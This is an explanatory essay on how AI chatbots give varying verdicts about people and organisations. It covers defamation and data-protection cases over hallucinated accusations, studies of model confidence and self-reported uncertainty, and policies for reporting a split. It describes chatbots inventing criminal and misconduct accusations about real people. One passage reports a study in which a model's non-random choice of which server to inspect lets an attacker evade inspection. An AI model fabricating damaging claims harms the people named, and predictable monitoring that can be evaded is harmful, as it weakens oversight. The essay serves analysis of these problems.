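Judge Meghan Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that a defamation claim in Delaware needs a defamatory statement about the plaintiff, a third party who receives it and would understand it as defamatory, and an injury. Under the Supreme Court's *Milkovich* decision, an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts, and "not trustworthy" might be such an opinion.

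One reader can be enough for a claim. The number of readers mainly affects how much harm there was, so Harbour Aid could still have a claim over what 40 donors read, even though the other 60 read that it is trustworthy.

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a single reader, a journalist named Riehl, who asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen the warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found no fault by OpenAI, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

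Unlike Riehl, a donor may never have caught a chatbot in an error. Courts also disagree about how much a disclaimer should count. In the Munich case, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument because the Overview was a self-contained statement that gave no sign of being unreliable. A reader who notices a general warning about mistakes still does not learn that the opposite verdict was almost as likely.

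Fault is the hardest element for a public figure to prove in the United States. The plaintiff must show *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. No employee reads a chatbot's sentence before a user does, so plaintiffs try to show that the company already knew what its model was likely to produce.

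The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is trying to do this. He complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to the company twice in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, none of which Google defends as true. On four different days, Google's AI linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Its accusations of sexual misconduct varied more. It also made two other accusations, one of abusive behaviour and one of stalking and harassment, involving an ex-wife who does not exist.

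Google objected that Starbuck had not shown what his two letters contained. Adams let the case proceed because the letters might have identified the statements at issue, but how specific a warning must be could matter a great deal at trial. Actual malice could be almost impossible to prove when a model's falsehoods keep changing if the company must have known about the exact one. But if any warning is enough, a single email could make the company answerable for everything the model later writes about that person.

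Starbuck also has to show that other people received the statements. He cites two people who approached him, and the AI's report that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams accepted the figure for now because a plaintiff at this stage only needs a possible case, but noted that it may be difficult to prove later. The figure may well be invented too. Google's records would be much better evidence, which is another reason outsiders struggle to learn what a chatbot tells other people.

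| Case | Most recent development |
|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. |
| Starbuck's suit against Meta | The parties settled in August 2025, and Starbuck then advised Meta on AI bias. |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google (Minnesota) | A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026. |
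| *Keene v. Google* (Illinois) | Part of the case survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October. |
| The publishers' case against Google (Munich) | The court ordered Google to stop the false claims in May 2026. Google said it would appeal. |

The suit against Meta was over a chatbot's false statement that Starbuck had taken part in the same riot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

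The Munich case comes closest to a verdict like Harbour Aid's. In response to a search for a publisher's name and "scam", Google's AI Overview said the company "is known for dubious business practices", according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. This was an evaluation, but it had no factual basis because the Overview had confused the publishers with other firms. Google now faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Even a correction that works in 99% of runs could therefore be expensive.

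### Does a rare false statement show a defective design?

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, the judge replied that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. The court gave weight to expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, but Goldman's blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

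Even a low error rate can do considerable harm. If a false accusation appears in one run in 1,000 and 100,000 people ask, about 100 will read it. A tester would need roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a developer could miss it despite careful testing.

Under American product law, if one bottle in a million explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the maker is generally liable however careful it was, because that bottle departed from its design. A bad run does not depart from the model's design, since the model sampled its words as intended. The plaintiff would have to argue that the design itself was defective, usually by showing that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm.

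Wolf River's case suggests an alternative, which is for the system to check accusations against its own sources. The company alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claims attributed to them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Such a check might have caught that. Developers can also test for defamation before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists defamation of private persons among the manual tests of the Swiss open model it describes.

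By itself, a rare falsehood is therefore weak evidence that the design is defective. It is stronger evidence if a practical safeguard would have stopped it. The case for a defect is strongest after a complaint, when the developer knows which name and claim to test. A 60/40 split in verdicts on Harbour Aid is harder to call a defect, because each verdict may rest on true facts.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general legal principles can handle new technologies without special statutes. Adams did decide Google's motion on ordinary defamation precedents, but left the new questions about AI for later.

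### Accuracy in EU data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand that an organization correct inaccurate personal data about them, even if the errors haven't damaged their reputation. Organizations that handle personal data must also keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb used this principle in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun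 to search the web for people's names and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

Variance makes it unclear what a correction would involve. A clerk can change a wrong date of birth in a database and check that the change was saved. A model may have only some probability of generating the false story about Holmen, with no stored sentence to correct. Adding a web search or blocking his name changes what users see, but a few answers without the story can't prove that it will never return.

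An opinion can be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and that their accuracy has to be judged by the purpose of the data. A candidate can't have a comment corrected just because it is harsh. But the data could be inaccurate if someone mixed up two candidates' papers, or if the comments did not properly record the examiner's assessment.

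Suppose a model judges the director of Harbour Aid untrustworthy. By analogy with the mixed-up papers, the verdict would be inaccurate if it rested on another person's record. The point about recording an assessment could apply more widely. If the model calls the director trustworthy in 60% of runs, a flat "not trustworthy" is a poor record of its overall assessment. A provider could answer that the model has no assessment beyond the one it writes in each run, or that the purpose was only to generate an answer. The first reply would make it hard to defend the verdict as an informed judgement. *Nowak* concerned a human examiner, so it doesn't settle the matter.

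### Private persons, public figures and organizations

Private persons have the strongest claim to protection. In American defamation law they can usually succeed by proving negligence, while public figures must prove actual malice. Public figures have usually sought attention, and they can respond publicly. Walters, for example, had a radio audience of about 1.2 million per quarter-hour, while Holmen had no comparable audience.

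Models also tend to have the least evidence about private people, and may fill the gap with invented facts or facts about someone else, as happened to Holmen and Battle. Few people ask about a private person, so a false answer can go unnoticed for a long time, and those who do ask may be employers or landlords. A model with no record of someone's conduct has no grounds for judging their character.

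There is usually far more text about a public figure, though one episode can dominate it, as Roose found. Voters have good reason to want a frank assessment of a senator. A senator has to put up with harsh opinions but can still insist that the facts behind them are true.

Organizations vary more than individuals do. Large companies leave a long public record, while a small charity may have only its accounts and a few news stories. Organizations can sue for defamation, but the GDPR protects only living people, so Harbour Aid couldn't use it, although its director could. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific losses, including a cancelled $150,000 contract.

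Harbour Aid asks the public for money, so it has to accept that donors will ask whether it deserves any. In return, it can expect a correct description of both the audits and the complaint in any verdict on it.

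## Can a model report its own spread of verdicts?

Anyone can find Harbour Aid's 60/40 split by running the prompt 100 times. It would take much less computing if the model stated the split in the same answer as the verdict. It helps to know whether an assistant can do this before asking whether it should.

### Four measures of confidence

At least four quantities could be taken as the model's confidence that Harbour Aid is trustworthy. The last two entries below are invented.

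| Quantity | How to get it | Harbour Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | Run the prompt 100 times and count | 60% "trustworthy" |
| Token probability | Read the probability of "trustworthy" at the point where the verdict appears | 75% in some runs, 25% in others |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model to add a number | "I'm 85% sure" |
| Worded hedge | Read the qualifying words | "very likely trustworthy" |

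The token probability depends on what the model has already written. In the earlier example it is 75% after an opening about the audits and 25% after one about the complaint, so no single run shows the overall 60%. In a reasoning model it may be close to 0% or 100%, because the reasoning has often settled the verdict before the model states it. For this reason, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), mainly counts answers over repeated runs.

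"I'm 85% sure" could mean an 85% chance that the charity deserves trust, or that the model would give the same verdict again. These two probabilities can differ without either being wrong. A model that put the chance that Harbour Aid deserves trust at 60%, and always gave the more likely verdict, would be right to report 60% even though every run ended in "trustworthy".

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's stated confidence should reflect how repeatable its answer is. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it could well give a conflicting one. They call this *faithful uncertainty*. It differs from calibration, which compares confidence with the truth. A model that said "60% sure" about everything and was right 60%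 of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its hedges wouldn't help anyone tell a close case from a clear one.

Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is achievable because it requires information only about the model, whereas knowing whether an answer is true requires information about the world. That makes it possible in principle, but the model still has to express that information about itself in its answer.

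### Scoring a summary against the runs

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, using a score called SelfReflect. It measures how well a short summary, such as "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille", describes all the answers a model might give.

To compute the score, they draw 50 answers to a question from the model, then 50 more as test answers. They hide one word at a time in each test answer and have a judge model predict the hidden word twice, once given the first 50 answers and once given only the summary. If the summary carries the same information as the 50 answers, the two predictions match. The score is the average distance between the predictions, so lower is better.

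Suppose a test answer is "Harbour Aid looks ____". After reading 50 answers, 60% of which said "trustworthy", the judge would give that word a probability of about 60%. A summary that just called the charity trustworthy would lead the judge to a probability close to 100% and score badly, while "I lean towards trustworthy, about 60/40" would score well.

The SelfReflect score is good at catching omissions. It ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities or details 94.2% of the time, while a judge model that simply rated the summaries did so 47.9% of the time. SelfReflect is worse at catching wrong proportions, which matter most for a 60/40 split. When one summary gave percentages and another only listed the same answers with "or" between them, it ranked the one with percentages higher 83.5% of the time.

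Kirchhof and colleagues applied the score to 20 open models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 4 Scout, using 1,000 factual questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The baseline was the model's *greedy* answer, given at temperature zero, which mentions no alternatives. They compared it with two prompts that asked for a summary in one pass, one of which had the model reason about the possibilities first. They also had each model summarize 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The scores below are in thousandths.

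| Model | Greedy answer | One-pass summary | One-pass summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Neither one-pass prompt consistently beat the greedy answer. A few small models gained a point or two, and most larger ones got worse. All four models trained specifically for reasoning scored worse with a one-pass summary than with a greedy answer. Summaries of 20 sampled answers beat the greedy answer for 15 of the 16 other models. On answers from Qwen2.5 72B, the model's summaries of its samples scored 88, close to the 90 scored by summaries people wrote.

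The greedy answer is hard to beat partly because many factual questions have no spread to report. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half the questions, so that answer was the ideal summary. When the model reasoned about the possibilities, its summary mentioned several answers in 36% of questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. The greedy answer had the opposite fault, naming only one answer in the 46% of questions where the samples varied.

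If an assistant resembles these models, it therefore can't be relied on to describe its own spread when it answers only once. When asked for every verdict it might give on a charity, it can always produce one for and one against, and it may do this even for a charity it would call trustworthy in all 100 runs. A donor who read "opinions could differ on Harbour Aid" would not know whether the model's own verdicts differed from run to run.

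A provider could avoid this problem by generating ten answers in the background and showing the user a summary. Ten runs on Harbour Aid would include both verdicts 99.4% of the time, so the donor would almost always learn that the case was close. The proportions would still be rough, because the ten runs would lean towards "not trustworthy" about one time in six and split evenly about one time in five. Two donors could therefore read summaries that lean in opposite directions.

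### Describing odds and producing them

A model may also fail to act on odds it can state. In the biased-coin experiment that Hu and colleagues review, from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto's *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), the model's next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds in the prompt. The model came much closer when it stated the odds or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

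They found a similar gap when models had to reproduce how groups of people answer opinion questions. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move between answers to match the real responses. For GPT-4, the error was 0.229 when it stated the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample responses, and 0.550 when they took the percentages from its token probabilities. Treating every answer as equally likely would have given an error of 0.363.

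Writing 30 flips in one reply may be easier because the model can balance later flips against earlier ones. Donors ask in separate conversations, so the model has no access to its earlier answers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed to reproduce any of 15 probability distributions when each number came from a separate request.

More recent models have the same difficulty. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems that each called for a random outcome, asked each one 100 separate times, and checked whether the results were statistically compatible with the right distribution. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. No model passed 40%. Reasoning raised some scores but did not eliminate the difficulty.

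Gu and colleagues show why this can matter. They asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not guess which would go unguarded. With equal odds, an attacker who always picked the same server would escape inspection 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, an attacker who had noticed the pattern in its choices would escape 99.9% of the time, because it almost never inspected one of the servers. The models often correctly identified that the choice should be uniform, and they could turn a random number supplied to them into a draw from the right distribution. Their difficulty was in producing the random number themselves.

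The wording of the odds also affects the result. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B draw 0s and 1s at each of 101 probabilities. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the model's frequencies were off by 25 percentage points on average. Giving both probabilities cut the error to 12 points.

They reduced it further by having software make an initial draw and asking the model only whether to accept it. To imitate a 70/30 coin with a fair one, the model should accept every head and about 43% of tails, and reject the other tails. Heads then make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43), or 70%, of the accepted flips. The average error across all wordings fell from 20 points to 6.

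The model can copy the coin's odds from the prompt, but Harbour Aid's 60/40 split is written nowhere, which makes it harder to report. A model that states a coin's odds correctly has therefore not shown that it can report the split in its own verdicts.

### Stated confidence against repeated runs

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four measures of a model's confidence on the same questions: the token probability of its chosen option, how often ten runs agreed, the hedge it expressed in words, and the confidence it stated as a percentage. The study tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

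Of the four confidence measures, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement between runs, the worded hedge and the stated percentage. When stating percentages, models favoured multiples of five, and some reported less than 25% confidence in their answer to a question with four options, though a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Chatbots usually judge charities in free text, where token probability lost its advantage. In a smaller test without answer options, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.54 for token probability and 0.49 for hedges, both very large.

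Other studies disagree about whether agreement between repeated runs is a better signal than a model's stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse on 100 trivia questions. They measured how often each signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence stated along with the answer scored 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, while agreement with three extra answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. Agreement with three extra answers is a coarse measure because it can take only four values. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found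 that neither signal was reliable enough alone to decide when a model should decline to answer hard questions.

All these studies test which signal better predicts that an answer is correct, not whether the model can report its spread. Meyer and colleagues found that for four of one model's nine errors, the extra answers all agreed with the wrong answer. If the model had stated low confidence in those four answers, that confidence would have been a better guide to whether they were correct but a worse guide to what the model would say if asked again.

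The confidence figures a model gives also depend on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues used differently worded but equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With an 80% cut-off for accepting an answer, this changed between 4% and 9% of decisions.

### Training a model to report its consistency

If a model can't report its spread when asked, training might teach it to. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57.2% of them right. Cacioli ran each of 2,000 training questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. The aim was to teach the model to state this confidence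 in a single answer, without the repeated runs.

Cacioli registered the plan before collecting the evaluation data. The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The attempt failed, as the stated confidence's score on the measure that Meyer and colleagues used fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the level of chance, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to say 95% about everything. The plan called for stopping after such a result.

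In an unplanned experiment, Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The score rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence figures in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come just from learning the format. But accuracy on trivia again fell by about 7.5 points, and almost all of the trained model's confidence figures were either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22% of the time.

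A model that has learned to give only two figures can't report a 60/40 split. This limitation comes largely from the training data, since the ten runs were all right or all wrong on 84.6% of the questions, leaving few examples in between. The targets also measured how many answers were correct rather than how many matched, so if the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% even though it had been perfectly consistent. The experiment therefore trained the model to estimate its accuracy more than its spread.

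Kirchhof and colleagues describe earlier research that tried to get a model to report the spread of its answers. The researchers summarized many of the model's answers and trained it to write such summaries unaided. However, they used a judge model to rate the results, and tests by Kirchhof and colleagues show that such ratings miss small omissions.

Yona and colleagues see promise in early results from special prompts, training and changes to a model's internal activity, but they identify two obstacles. First, training changes the model, so the targets can go out of date. A model trained to report that it calls Harbour Aid trustworthy 60% of the time might do so 80% of the time by the end of training. Second, the model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. It would then hedge about small charities in general, including those on which its verdict never changes.

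### When there is no answer key

Most of these tests use questions with a known answer, and Yona and colleagues explicitly exclude contested claims. Without a known answer, nobody can check whether a stated 60% matches the truth about Harbour Aid, or compute Cacioli's targets. But a tester can still check whether the 60% matches the share of runs that gave that verdict. SelfReflect never uses the right answer, so it would work on verdicts without changes.

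Existing methods could be adapted to test whether a model can report its own spread of verdicts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts the probabilities it will give for two actions after reasoning step by step. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares each sentence of an answer with other sampled answers. Each comparison scores 0 if the other answer supports the sentence, 0.5 if it doesn't address the sentence and 1 if it contradicts the sentence. If 60 runs support "Harbour Aid is trustworthy" and 40 contradict it, the sentence's average score is 0.4.

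For verdicts, a tester could ask a model in how many of 100 fresh conversations it would call a charity trustworthy, then run the 100 conversations. The test would need many charities with different splits, because a model that always answered "60" would be exactly right about Harbour Aid but 35 points off on the 95/5 charity. Having a different model predict the first model's splits would also help. If it did equally well, the first model's success would not require special access to its own verdicts.

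*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives reason to expect the outsider to do well. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour hardly tracked their measured behaviour, with an average score of 0.04. Giving a model a record of its past behaviour raised its prediction score to 0.19, but an analyst given the same record scored 0.28.

There is little evidence from the newest models on questions without an answer key. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the probability of everyday conclusions, before and after they learned a further fact. When asked for a single probability, models often chose an extreme figure. When asked for five estimates with a weight for each, all 15 model set-ups used the extremes less, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Asking for five estimates could therefore make a verdict on Harbour Aid sound less certain. But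 the five estimates come from one answer, and Jhang did not compare them with the spread of verdicts over separate runs.

A correct percentage would also leave out why the verdicts vary. Yona and colleagues point out that different causes need different hedges. "I know little about this charity" and "It depends how much weight you give one complaint" could both accompany a 60/40 split, but a donor would respond to them differently. The model would have to identify the cause as well as the percentage.

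### How readers understand the hedge

Even an accurate hedge works only if readers interpret it correctly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain" into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

Models and people put the expressions in the same order and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People also disagree among themselves about "possible", with some taking it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near a half. If a model writes "It is possible that Harbour Aid misused donations" to express an even chance, some donors will read it as a serious warning and others as a remote risk.

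Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. If models use the words as they interpret them, "Harbour Aid is unlikely to deserve your trust" sounds harsher to a donor than the number the model attaches to "unlikely" would justify. Models also gave "likely" and "probable" higher numbers than people do. The gap seemed slightly larger for the negative words, but Petridis and colleagues considered the difference too small to treat as established.

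People also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to rate how sure an AI seemed in 80 hedged answers, using a range instead of a single figure. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and two readers' ranges for the same hedge sometimes did not overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. A hedge that conveys the right level of confidence about Harbour Aid in English could therefore mislead donors when translated.

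Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it was accurate. Three paragraphs about the complaint that end in "possibly not trustworthy" might therefore deter more donors than one line with the same hedge.

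## Should an assistant report the spread, settle on one verdict or give none?

The SelfReflect tests found that a model that answers only once is poor at indicating how much its answers vary. But a provider can run a question many times in the background and then decide what to show. When a donor asks "Is Harbour Aid trustworthy?", the provider has at least six options.

| Policy | What the donor reads | Runs per answer |
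|---|---|---|
| One sampled verdict | "Yes, Harbour Aid is trustworthy." (40% of donors read the opposite.) | 1 |
| One verdict with a hedge | "I think Harbour Aid is probably trustworthy, despite a serious complaint." (40% read "probably not".) | 1 |
| Majority verdict | "Yes, Harbour Aid is trustworthy." (Nearly every donor reads this.) | About 100 |
| The spread | "In 100 runs I said yes 60 times and no 40 times." | 100 |
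| Evidence and standards, no verdict | "Its audits are good, but it drew a serious complaint in 2023. If you mainly want your money spent as promised, the audits matter more. If one serious complaint rules a charity out for you, this one may." | 1 |
| Refusal | "I can't judge whether particular charities are trustworthy." | 1 |

A donor can't tell a sampled verdict from a majority verdict by reading it, because the words are the same. But donors who ask the same question may get different verdicts if each one is sampled, while they would all get the same majority verdict.

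### One run, flat or hedged

By default, a chatbot gives a sampled verdict, meaning the result of a single run. The best defence of this policy is that charities like Harbour Aid, whose verdicts split 60/40, are unusual. For the 95/5 charity, one run gives the more common verdict 95% of the time, so a vote over eleven runs would take eleven times the computation to change about five answers in 100. The policy works badly for Harbour Aid, because 40 donors in 100 get the less common verdict with no warning that it varies between runs.

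The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends hedging uncertain answers (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking alone isn't enough to decide when to hedge, because the decision also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and a verdict has a 60% chance of being right. Stating it flatly earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average, hedging it earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and giving no answer earns 2. With these points, the flat verdict is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a confident error loses 4 points instead of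 scoring 0, the flat verdict earns only 0.8 on average, and hedging is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50% and 83%.

These sums need a probability that the verdict is right, and Harbour Aid's 60/40 split isn't one. The hedge can also change between runs, so that one donor reads "probably" and the next "probably not". OpenAI's 2025 guidance adds that when a user asks for an opinion, the model should present its answer as subjective rather than uncertain. "In my view, Harbour Aid isn't trustworthy" would fit that guidance, but it suggests a settled view that the next run may contradict. A more useful hedge would describe the case, as in "This is a close call, because the audits are good and the complaint is serious." That sentence would be accurate in nearly every run, whichever verdict the run produced.

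### The majority verdict

A provider could run the prompt 101 times, an odd number to avoid ties, and show the more common verdict. About 98% of donors would then read that Harbour Aid is trustworthy, and the chance that two donors got opposite verdicts would fall from 48% to about 4%. The charity would also benefit, even if the majority verdict were unfavourable, because it could find out what nearly everyone was reading and contest it.

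Voting removes noise but not bias, and it can make the effects of bias much larger. Suppose Harbour Aid gets "trustworthy" in 60% of runs, but a charity with the same record and a foreign head office gets it in only 45% because the model is biased. With single runs, the gap is 15 percentage points. With a vote over enough runs, Harbour Aid almost always passes and the foreign charity almost always fails, so the gap approaches 100 points. If the bias had instead lowered a charity's share from 85% to 70%, both charities would pass the vote, which would hide the bias.

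Wording can have the same effect. "Can people trust Harbour Aid?" gets a yes in 45% of runs, so donors who ask it that way would get a majority verdict of no when everyone else gets yes.

A vote also hides how close a case is. If the model splits 51/49 on a charity, a large enough vote gives every donor the same verdict with no sign of the split. But with 101 runs, the less common verdict would still win about 42% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take nearly 6,800 runs. A provider could save money by voting once and reusing the result, but then every donor would read the same verdict even if that one vote came out the way it did by chance.

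At late-2025 prices, 100 short answers to the same question cost between 3 and 95 cents, depending on the model. A foundation could easily pay that before making a grant, but the operator of a free chatbot that answers millions of questions a day probably couldn't pay it for every question.

### The spread itself

Reporting the spread ("In 100 runs I said yes 60 times") gives the donor more information about the model than a single verdict or none would. But the donor asked about the charity, and may well read the answer as a 60% chance that Harbour Aid is trustworthy.

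That reading would be a mistake, because the count depends on the model's settings as well as on the charity. At a temperature of 0.1, the count could be 98 for the same model and the same evidence about Harbour Aid.

A split could still be useful evidence about a charity if someone had compared earlier splits with what later happened. Suppose a regulator investigated 200 charities on which the model had split about 60/40, and cleared 160 of them. A similar charity with the same split would have about an 80% chance of being sound. The 80% comes from the regulator's findings, while the split only shows which group the charity belongs to. A donor who sees "60 times" has no such record.

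Mistaking agreement between runs for evidence would do more harm where the verdict never varies. The model condemned the invented charity, which had no public record, in all 100 runs. Reported as a spread, that result sounds like overwhelming proof, although the model had no grounds for any of the verdicts.

A better version might be, "About 60 in 100 of my answers about this charity are favourable. That describes my answers, not the chance that the charity is honest." An experiment could test whether the second sentence helps. One group of donors would read only the count, another would read the count with the warning, and a third would read that there was a 60% chance the charity was honest. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the charity was honest and decide how much of $100 to give. If the first group answered like the third, the count alone would be misleading.

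OpenAI's 2025 guidance also says its models should express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. "I could easily have given the opposite answer" would follow that guidance and be harder to mistake for a statistic about Harbour Aid. It would be less precise, but most donors don't need to know whether the split is 60/40 or 55/45.

### Evidence without a verdict, and refusal

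An assistant can set out the audits, the complaint and the standards a donor might apply without giving a verdict, which leaves the judgement to the donor. This is the best policy if the split comes from a disagreement over values, since the model has no special authority to decide how much one complaint should count. It also gives the donor facts to check, which a verdict of "not trustworthy" does not.

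OpenAI gives a similar example in the 2025 Spec, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed a reason. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states one reason as fact and one that only calls the matter speculation.

Leaving out the verdict does not remove the variance. If 70% of runs begin with the audits and 30% with the complaint, donors may still form different impressions. Almost none of the Princeton project's election answers contained an endorsement, yet their emphasis leaned towards the user's party. A provider could reduce the variance by fixing the order of the evidence and checking that every answer mentions both the audits and the complaint. If the complaint appeared in only 90% of runs, about 100 of every 1,000 donors would read an answer that omitted it.

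The other danger is false balance. If a charity has twenty clean audits and one trivial complaint, an answer that gives each side a paragraph makes an excellent charity look doubtful. Under the 2025 Spec, models should give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, and avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view. But deciding the right proportion requires much of the judgement that the answer was supposed to leave to the donor.

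A refusal avoids that problem and spares Harbour Aid a damaging statement that the model might have reversed a minute later. It makes most sense when the question is about a private person and the model has nothing reliable to go on. If the assistant always refused, it would also protect fraudulent charities, because donors would get no warning about them. OpenAI argues in its 2025 guidance on polarizing topics that refusals are an agenda in their own right because they implicitly endorse the status quo.

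Refusals also need to be consistent. If a model refuses in 25% of runs, a donor who keeps asking will soon get a verdict, so the refusal protects nobody. If it refuses more often for small charities than for large ones, small charities lose recommendations they may deserve.

### What OpenAI and other developers want

An example in the 2025 Spec closely resembles the draw over Harbour Aid. A user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in the acceptable reply the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and has landed on yes. Both answers involve chance, but only the user in the debate knows it. The earlier tests of random choice suggest that the model's "coin" may not be fair, and a user would have to ask many times to find out.

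OpenAI is more reserved about named politicians. When a user asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, the approved answer follows the policy of giving evidence without a verdict. The model says it has no personal political beliefs and offers to discuss both presidents' policies and time in office.

Several rules in the 2025 version apply indirectly to variance. Under one, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth is a lie of omission. A model that answers once may lack the information that another run could produce the opposite verdict, in which case it would not be deliberately withholding it. A provider that has run the question 100 times and shows only "trustworthy" has less of an excuse.

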